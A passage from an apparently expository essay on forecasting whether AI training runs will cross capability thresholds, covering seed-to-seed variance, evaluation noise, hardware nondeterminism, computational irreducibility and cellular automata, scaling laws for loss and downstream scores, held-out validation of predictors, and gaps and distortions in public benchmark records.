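van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, seem at first to contradict all this. They had trained and released the additional Pythia seeds, and they found training highly consistent. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both of which had suffered sudden spikes in their training loss. But they were averaging over whole benchmarks. On individual questions, agreement between seeds was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Seeds can differ in what they have learned and still produce nearly the same average, so chance is a bigger problem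 for a forecast about one narrow ability than for a forecast about a broad score.

### The probability and the outcome

If some runs of a design succeed and others fail, the next run is like a flip of a coin with an unknown bias. More runs improve the estimate of p, the probability that a run of this design succeeds, but the outcome of the next run remains uncertain.

Suppose p is 0.3. The standard error of an estimate from n runs is

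√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80 runs this is √(0.3 × 0.7/80), or about 0.05. The forecaster would probably estimate p at somewhere between 0.25 and 0.35.

The law of total variance splits the variance of the next run's outcome, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, into an epistemic part, which is the variance of p, and a part due to chance. Before any runs, a forecaster who thought every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely would have a total variance of 0.25. The epistemic part would be 1/12, or a third of the total. After 80 runs with 24 successes, the total is about 0.21. The epistemic part is about 0.05², or roughly 1% of the total, and the rest is due to chance.

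A few runs provide much less evidence. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the probability that three runs all fail is 0.7³, or 34%, and the probability that they all succeed is about 3%. Somebody who trained three models would therefore see identical outcomes about 37% of the time, and might conclude that the seed made no difference.

Chance in each run can also coexist with near certainty about the group. If five developers each make one independent attempt with p at 0.3, the probability that at least one succeeds is

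1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

A regulator can be fairly confident about whether any company will cross the threshold, even though nobody can predict which one. The same calculation applies to one company that trains five models and keeps the best.

The 83% assumes that the companies' outcomes are independent, which is doubtful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found very regular patterns in their scores, which he suspects arise because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. If so, the developers' chances of success may be linked, like those of the ten developers who relied on one new training method. For example, half of the plausible designs might have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0. If all five companies chose the same kind of design, each would still have a 30% chance of success, but the probability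 that at least one succeeds would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%.

Different seeds don't solve this problem, since they vary only what happens within a design. The 80 Qwen2.5 models all inherited most of their weights from one training run. Their results are a good guide to what happens when somebody retrains that model's last layers. If the developer had trained the original model with another seed, the proportion of successes might have been different for all 80.

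### Testing one model repeatedly

Random variation in testing can be mistaken for chance differences between training runs. Language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so a trained model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even though its weights haven't changed.

Wang separates this from a further kind of variation, which comes from the choice of questions. If A is the result on a question x when the model's random choices are ε, then

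Var(A) = Varₓ(E[A|x]) + Eₓ(Var[A|x])

This is again the law of total variance. The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and the second measures how much the model's results vary when it answers the same question again. Repeating the test reduces the error from varying results, but only new questions reduce the error from differences in difficulty. In Wang's comparisons between models on the same questions, varying results were usually the larger source of error.

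Luck in testing can be mistaken for luck in training, as an invented example shows. Suppose a threshold requires a score of at least 50% on 100 tasks, and a model has a 47% chance of completing each one. Its true ability is just below the threshold, but on a single test it will score 50% or more about 31% of the time. An observer who saw ten such models, each tested once, might report that about three had crossed and conclude that p was 0.3, even though all ten were equally able and none had crossed. If the developer tested each model 20 times and averaged the scores, each model's chance of appearing to cross would fall below 1%.

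Published comparisons differ on whether chance affects scores more in testing or in training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that retesting fixed models on 30 competition mathematics problems gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, while three separate training runs of its method differed by only 0.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of 1,000 test items implied an error of about 3.4 points either way, but variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the ratio found in one experiment applies to another. The safe design is to train several models and test each one several times. The differences among one model's scores then measure chance in testing, and any extra variation between models comes from training.

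### Rounding and hardware

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can therefore change its result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Large models involve enormous numbers of additions, which different chips and software may carry out in different orders.

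This is a common but incomplete explanation for why chatbots give varying answers even with random word choice switched off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load. As the load changes, the server processes different numbers of requests together, which changes the arithmetic. A forum summary of the post, with the same title, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, and only one after engineers changed the software.

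Rounding can also affect capability test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of chips can alter a reasoning model's answers and accuracy. A slight rounding difference near the start can lead the model to follow a different line of reasoning.

Small numerical differences can have lasting effects during training. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the accuracy of a small image-recognition network varied across 50 training runs with the same seed, with a standard deviation 74% as large as for runs with different seeds. Because variances add, unlike standard deviations, squaring this ratio gives a fairer comparison and suggests that hardware accounted for about 55% of the variance. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single weight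 by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced roughly as much variation as any other source of randomness.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found similar sensitivity in a language model. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model arithmetic puzzles. In six runs they kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the software divided up each batch of work, which would make no difference if computer arithmetic were exact. Across the runs, the models solved 33% to 46% of the puzzles and admitted 19% to 85% of their failures.

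This supports Georgii and colleagues' argument about amplification, but their claim that the results are unrepeatable is too strong as a general rule. When Feng and colleagues repeated a run with an identical setup, they got the same result to the last bit in all five attempts. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports controlling rounding precisely enough to replicate training runs across three types of chip. Engineers can therefore remove hardware randomness if they accept the overhead. Doing so makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show in advance how the first run will turn out.

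### A forecast for each seed

All the uncertainty about the next run counts as chance only if the forecaster can observe nothing that distinguishes one seed from another. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) claims to have found something that distinguishes them. The paper is a single-author preprint dated July 2026, so readers can't rely on peer review. Howe registered his predictions before collecting the data, but in his own public code repository rather than with an independent body.

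Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage. A model with this ability that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Earlier research had found that a simpler attention head, which looks at the immediately preceding item, forms first. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. He recorded when the simpler head passed a fixed strength and when induction appeared.

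The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The early signal came a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The models acquired induction in nearly the same order as they showed the signal, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all acquired induction within their windows.

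He then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It caught 10 out of 10 when he made the model wider and repetition rarer, and 9 out of 10 when he used a different artificial language of the same type.

Howe tested the signal for false alarms on models that couldn't learn induction, either because they had only one layer or because they had no repetition in their training data. The signal gave no false alarms in the original kind of language. He then designed a harder language in which looking at the preceding item was useful in itself, and the signal gave false alarms in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction. Combining the signal with a direct measure of the model's copying ability removed those false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

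The combined signal gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked models. That is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, because at a 9% rate, 33 runs would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. This result also applies only to the ways Howe prevented learning.

Several of his predictions failed, and he lists them:

- He expected his signal to beat the training loss at ranking the models. The loss did equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.
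- The fixed gap of 975 steps did not hold. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made the gap 2.27 times as long.
- In earlier experiments on other small networks, a different warning signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice. In a confirmation test it turned out to be responding mostly to the changes Howe had made to the training, not to the approaching ability.

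After the second failure, Howe noticed that, across 80 runs, the signal appeared when about 84% of the time to induction had passed, whatever the settings. He turned this into a new rule, which worked on all five new runs. Five runs is a small sample, and he has no confirmed explanation for the 84% figure.

If the result holds, much of the apparent chance variation came from missing information. Before training, someone who knew the settings could only place the onset within a range of 1,750 steps, but looking inside the model at the right moment could narrow that range to 300 steps. Uncertainty about the seed's effect on timing would then be mostly epistemic for a developer with access to the weights during training, but irreducible for an outsider or anyone who had to decide before the run began.

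There are two reasons not to extend this to every case of chance. First, all 30 of Howe's ordinary models learned induction, and the only models that failed were ones he had made incapable of it. He showed that the signal could predict when a run would succeed, but he did not test it on a design like those of Zhao and colleagues, in which some seeds succeed and others fail under the same conditions.

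The other is that some of the relevant chance events may not have happened yet. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices the model made when generating its later practice answers. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. They were identical when the continuations began, so no measurement of the saved state could have distinguished them. This was the most extreme of eight such tests, and the typical standard deviation was about 10 percentage points. The share of puzzles solved varied much less, so the result gives more reason to doubt forecasts of behaviour than forecasts of ability.

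Chance differences seem to arise later in some kinds of training than in others. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this effect faded quickly as training continued. Where that pattern holds, a forecaster could learn a good deal soon after a run starts.

### From small models to frontier runs

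Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that cross thresholds, because repeating large training runs is expensive. If one of the largest runs costs about $500 million in computing, five seeds would cost $2.5 billion. Even for smaller models, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs for lack of computing power. Its three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed, had average scores that differed by only 0.5 points.

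*Signal and Noise* (2025) treats retraining large models with new seeds as too expensive and proposes measuring the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. That may be a reasonable guide to small fluctuations. But if a run is in the upper cluster, those checkpoints will all be in it too, so they can't show that another seed would have failed.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) came closer to a realistic test in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, where they trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On most of the 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation of their scores was below one percentage point. But all ten models were still at about the guessing level on MMLU when training ended, so none made the kind of crossing that had divided the Qwen2.5 models. A 13-billion-parameter model did make a sudden jump on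 MMLU after about 800 billion tokens (pieces of text), but they trained it only once, so the result doesn't show whether a run with another seed would have jumped at the same point.

There is evidence that chance matters less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This fits the experiments in which larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models succeeded more reliably.

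However, those larger models were doing tasks that had become easy for them. Threshold forecasts concern abilities that the newest models may be barely able to learn, and Zhao and colleagues found that this is where some runs learn the ability and others don't. A frontier model may be large enough that chance no longer affects whether it learns to count, but still affects whether it learns to carry out a long cyberattack. Nobody has shown this, because nobody has published dozens of frontier runs with different seeds.

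Larger models may not vary less between runs when they are trained with reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues retrained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times, and the share of puzzles it solved ranged from 30% to 62%. Across 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the range was only 34% to 49%. They advise against comparing the two directly because they set up the larger model differently. A developer could still test for chance differences by repeating the reinforcement learning stage from a saved model, which avoids the cost of repeating the whole training run. This would measure chance variation from that last stage but would miss any from the original training.

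The kind of ability may affect how much training runs differ as much as the size of the model does. Feng and colleagues taught a model to say a polite phrase without any rule for when to use it. After further training, the phrase's frequency ranged from zero to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end. An ability that a developer trains for directly may therefore be more repeatable than one that appears as a by-product.

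Even if chance does affect frontier runs, it may shift the date of a crossing too little to matter to a forecaster. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, and the next three have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of crossing the threshold. If luck is independent between models, the chance that at least one has crossed is 30% after the first, 72% after the second and 97% after the third. It is hard to predict which model will cross because that depends on the seed, but very likely that one of the three will. This is much more useful to a government preparing for the next year and a half than to a company deciding whether its very next model needs safeguards.

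## Testing whether the outcome can be known without running the training

Even if a developer removes every source of chance from a training run, the run may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find its result with less computation than the run itself takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram develops this idea in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), mainly through very simple programs called cellular automata.

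### Rule 110

The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule gives the new value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them so that a rule's number, in eight-digit binary, lists its new values. The number 110 is 01101110 in binary, which gives this rule:

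| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The 1 has a 0 on each side, which is the combination 010, so it stays 1. The cell to its left is in the middle of 001, so it becomes 1. The cell to its right is in the middle of 100, so it stays 0. Repeating this for every cell gives the following rows:

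| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Each step is easy, but the rows have no obvious pattern. The number of 1s goes 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 3, 5, 6.

Many calculations have a shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium that divides in two every generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 1,048,575 additions to reach the twentieth generation. Doubling the total each time takes only 20 steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the total without computing the earlier generations.

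Wolfram argues that rule 110 has no such general shortcut because it is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. It could therefore simulate any program used to predict it. A program that always reached the answer faster than rule 110 would have to reach it faster than itself, which is impossible. Wolfram suspects that irreducibility is common, both in automata with complex patterns and in nature.

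### From automata to training runs

Training is also a long computation in which each step depends on the one before. If Wolfram is right that most complex-looking computations are irreducible, the only way to learn whether a run will cross a threshold may be to carry it out. Nguyen (2026) supports part of this argument in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that mathematics and code completely specify neural networks and their training, at least in principle. Nguyen thinks the main limit on prediction is how hard the systems are to understand.

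A forecaster can have the code, data and seed that determine a training run's outcome, Y, and still not know Y. The only useful observation left is the run itself. This uncertainty involves neither chance nor missing data, and the law of total variance doesn't capture it. Given the code, data and seed, Y has no variance, but that would describe the forecaster's uncertainty only if they could work out everything that follows from what they know.

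However, nobody has proved that neural network training is irreducible. Even among the 256 simple automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof only for rule 110 when they wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). The concept is also unsettled. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) treats Wolfram's claim as a conjecture and tries to find a robust definition of irreducibility.

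A proof of irreducibility might not help a sceptic much. Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several meanings of irreducibility and argues that each rules out only prediction in every case, over infinite time, or with infinite precision. One meaning relies on the halting problem, the proven result that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But many programs can still each give the right answer for a large class of cases.

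Another meaning concerns how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. A method whose work grows faster can still be quicker on small problems, and a training run has a finite number of steps, so growth rates alone don't show which method is faster for that run. An approximate answer can also take much less work than an exact one. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns by checking every route would take impractically long, but people can often find a good route quickly.

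Some features of Rule 110 are easy to predict. Starting from a single 1, the left edge of the pattern moves one cell to the left at every step, while the right edge stays where it is. We can therefore know that the pattern will be 1,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without calculating every row.

Tabatabaei Ghomi shows that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability, but this doesn't show that training is predictable. A threshold forecast requires much less than the final value of every weight, but even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every starting row, whether a universal automaton will ever settle into a resting state. This result doesn't apply to a training run, because a training run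 has a fixed end. Still, the forecaster needs a simpler description of training that takes little computation and contains the answer.

### Predicting an automaton in blocks

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its details. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried it on all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if the left neighbor, the cell itself and the right neighbor are 111, 100 or 001.

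They divided the row into blocks of three cells and recorded a block as 1 if all three cells were 1, and as 0 otherwise. Three steps of rule 146 always changed the blocks in the same way as one step of rule 128. Rule 128 is much simpler, because a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are already 1.

This works because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the previous step. An unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at each step. Checking whether the starting row has at least 203 1s in a row is enough to tell whether there will be three in a row anywhere after 100 steps. Predicting every cell, however, might require running all 100 steps.

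Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but the result has limits. One of the 240, rule 146, looks irreducible, though nobody has proved that it is. They also reduced rule 110, which is proven irreducible, to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one step. They did this by recording a block of five cells as 1 only if it was 01010, a sequence that rule 110 never produces. They acknowledge that the resulting prediction is trivial.

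They combined rules 110 and 128 in a single automaton to show that a useful prediction is possible in principle. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but the part that follows rule 128 is easy to predict. The question for AI is whether the abilities that thresholds describe are more like the predictable part or the rest.

### Scaling laws for training loss

Training loss is a coarse description that researchers can predict well. A model may have billions of weights, but its loss is a single number. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is

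L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from small runs, then use the formula to calculate the loss of a larger run. If α is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many weights halves the second term.

The predictions can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a formula fitted only to small runs of models of particle physics data predicted the loss of five larger models to within 0.66%, although the largest used 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. For another set of models, *Skaling* (2026) reports a new formula with an average error of 0.60% on 112 high-compute runs left out of the fit, compared with an error 3.9 times as large for the standard formula.

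Such a law is easy to miss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained small models with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted the law to the best results at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, but its predictions were poor, and it became accurate only with 256. Someone who had stopped at 4 might have concluded that small runs can't be used to predict the results of large ones.

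These results suggest that we can learn something important about a training run without carrying it out. But thresholds concern particular abilities, which can differ between models with the same loss.

### Curves for particular abilities

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) recounts that OpenAI used models trained with a thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The prediction succeeded, but one success can't show how often such forecasts work. OpenAI also reported that performance on individual problems did not always improve steadily.

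*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at 46 tasks from an earlier experiment. Performance on 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no clear trend.

Lourie and colleagues based the 39% on how closely a simple curve fitted the results, not on how well it predicted new ones, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. The classification also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second experiment, three had noticeably different trends there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one experiment but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second experiment because the models'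 losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and say better methods might overcome the difficulties.

Krajewski and colleagues got much better results by predicting scores directly from the amount of computation, without predicting the loss first. They trained 130 models and tested them on 12 benchmarks, using the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation and Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Suppose ten times as much computation halves the right-hand side. A model with 50% correct would then improve to 71%, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 84%.

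Their formula predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit it, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score gave errors more than twice as large, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the score.

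This accuracy comes partly from leaving out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there would be no scores left to fit. The curves also apply only to a particular mix of training data. Models trained on general web text alone stayed at the level of guessing on code and maths. A developer that adds a new kind of data could therefore cross a threshold that the old curve would put far in the future.

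The gap in computation between the small and large runs also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, forecasts were reliable only if the largest fitted model had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will take almost three years to grow by a factor of 100, but only about 14 months to grow by the factor of 6.7 that Krajewski and colleagues tested.

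Newer methods may extend this range, even when small models score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made benchmarks easier by giving models hints. In one version, they put a worked solution in the prompt but hid some of its words. In another, a stronger model influenced the choice of each word in the answer. Scores rose smoothly as the hints got stronger, so they could fit one formula to both the amount of computation and hint strength, then set hint strength to zero to forecast the score without hints.

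They tested this on GSM8K with a family of models of increasing size. Without hints, models trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored near zero. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ operations and hints from a stronger model, they forecast the score of a model with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law based on the same small models was off by 13 points, and adding models with up to 10²² operations reduced its error only to 12 points.

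This is good evidence that the small models contained information that their ordinary scores did not show. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because the method needed correct solutions or a stronger model, and testers may have neither for a cyberattack that nobody has carried out. Only one model was trained with 10²³ operations, so luck may have made the forecast look better than it was. But across several other model families and harder benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard scaling laws.

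### A test on held-out runs

A forecaster can test whether a particular outcome can be predicted without running the training. The forecaster first sets the required precision, based on how large an error the decision can tolerate. The next step is to fit a predictor that needs little compute to smaller runs or early checkpoints, and use it to predict the results of larger runs that were not used in the fit. Finally, the forecaster compares the predictor's errors with those of a simple baseline, such as assuming that each model will score the same as the one before.

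The held-out runs should be larger than the fitted ones by about the same factor as the run the forecaster wants to predict. Most runs held out at random will lie between fitted runs, which makes the test too easy. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that small runs alone can never show that a result will carry over to larger ones, so somebody has to check at the larger scale. Several held-out runs are better than one because scores can vary with the random seed.

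If developers are likely to change their training methods, the held-out runs should include such changes. Howe did this across 466 small training runs, in which the changes altered the timing of an ability about a hundredfold. Predictors calibrated under one set of conditions did not stay calibrated under others.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) show why the baseline matters. They trained a small neural network to predict a language model's scores over the last 80% of a training run from the first 20%. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve, even though they gave the curve the model's actual future loss.

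The baseline ignored the new run and predicted the average score from earlier ones. Its error on MMLU was 3.9 points. A more flexible curve did slightly worse, with an error of 4.0, while the neural network's error was 2.0. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the neural network reduced the error much more, from 6.6 points to 0.5.

For a yes-or-no threshold, the forecaster can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it didn't), summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two weather forecasters who each name the right outcome on six days out of ten. The one who is 60% confident every day scores 0.48, and the one who is 90% confident scores 0.66. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5, so the overconfident forecaster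 does worse than that despite usually being right.

Suppose a company treats a score of 80% on a security benchmark as its threshold. It fits a predictor to its small models and tests it on three larger ones:

| Held-out model | Predicted score | Score of the previous model (baseline) | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| B | 35% | 27% | 39% |
| C | 56% | 39% | 51% |

The predictor's average error is 4 points, compared with 11 for the baseline. If it predicts 60% for the next model, the company has some reason to plan on the model staying below the threshold, because the margin of 20 points is five times the average error. If it predicts 78%, the margin is only 2 points, so the predictor isn't precise enough to settle the question, even though it beats the baseline. The company should also allow for a larger error than any in the table, because the predictor was tested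 on only three held-out models.

### What a failed prediction means

If the predictor does no better than the baseline, that shows only that this predictor failed. Irreducibility means that no possible shortcut works, and no number of failed attempts can prove that. For example, the standard law's 13-point miss on the GSM8K score did not show that the score was unforecastable, since van Adrichem and colleagues came much closer with the same small models.

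If several capable teams have tried different prediction methods and none has beaten the baseline, a company that must decide next month should act as if it can't predict the outcome.

A successful test is better evidence, because it shows that a shortcut exists for those runs at that precision. The shortcut may still not work for the next model. Performance can follow one curve over a range of model sizes and then change abruptly, as Lourie and colleagues found on some tasks.

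Even if uncertainty about the outcome is irreducible before training, the developer is going to train the model anyway and can test it before deciding whether to release it. If a safeguard has to be ready only by release, the developer has less time to prepare it but can still act.

Waiting to test the finished model is less helpful when safeguards have to be in place during training, as at OpenAI's Critical level, because the result would come too late. Tests at checkpoints could detect sooner when the model crosses the threshold. Waiting also doesn't help a government that needs years to prepare, or outsiders who learn the result only when the developer publishes it.

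## Testing for missing or faulty measurements

Waiting for a finished model helps only if somebody can measure what it can do. Some of the apparent unpredictability of AI comes from the tests rather than the models. A benchmark's scores level off when it runs out of hard questions, even if the models keep improving, and a change in the scoring rules can make the same models' scores jump. A forecaster who takes the scores at face value will see stalls and leaps in capability that never happened. This uncertainty is epistemic, because better measurement would reduce it.

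### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The dataset combined records of 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026.

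The plan was to relate the computing power used to train each system to its time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. If the gaps had been random, about 18 would have had both.

Which measurement was missing depended largely on whether the model was open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. The gap in horizons may be narrower outside Costa's sample, since METR's update log lists measurements of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Both gaps could be filled, because developers know how much computing power they used and METR could test more open-weight models.

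Costa also checked whether benchmarks kept the same scale when their makers revised them. METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one in January 2026, and seven systems in the record had results on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If a forecaster used old results for early models and new results for later ones, growth would appear about a fifth faster after the switch, even if AI progress had not sped up. The distortion may matter less over longer periods, because METR (2026) found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with both sets.

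Costa compared the scores of six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between the models were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro in percentages, but almost unchanged in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With so few models in common, Costa could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

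The record also depended heavily on METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 (73%) of its 71 quantitative results. Only six results came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa squared each source's share of the results and added the squares, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so although 16 sources contributed, the results were about as concentrated as if they had come from two equally large sources. Any bias in METR's tasks would affect all 52 of its results in a similar way.

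Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. It uses a hand-picked sample, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. It also covers only public evidence, and developers may have much fuller records. Costa concludes that a forecast with a specific date is also a claim about the tests it relies on, not that forecasting AI is impossible.

### Tests without enough hard tasks

METR gives each model tasks that skilled people have also attempted or whose length experts have estimated. It then fits a curve that can be written as

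p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of them took people 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

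Suppose one model has a horizon of 20 hours and another 80 hours, with β at 0.6 for both. On five 20-hour tasks, the first model should complete 2.5 on average and the second 3.5, so a fourfold difference in horizon changes the expected result by about one task.

The rest of the evidence comes from shorter tasks and depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. In March 2026, METR (2026) re-analysed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the original curve had to slope gently to fit those failures, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter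 task length.

Most benchmarks run out of hard questions in a similar way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores respond to the difference. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit is roughly the improvement between them. If α is 1, a one-unit improvement raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of a benchmark's range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. A forecaster who saw only the second pair of scores might think progress had almost stopped.

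Ho and colleagues used this formula to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but enough had taken more than one to link easy benchmarks to harder ones. This extends the record past the point where any one test stops being useful. The method works less well at the frontier because few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates how hard those are. A single capability number also hides differences between skills. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

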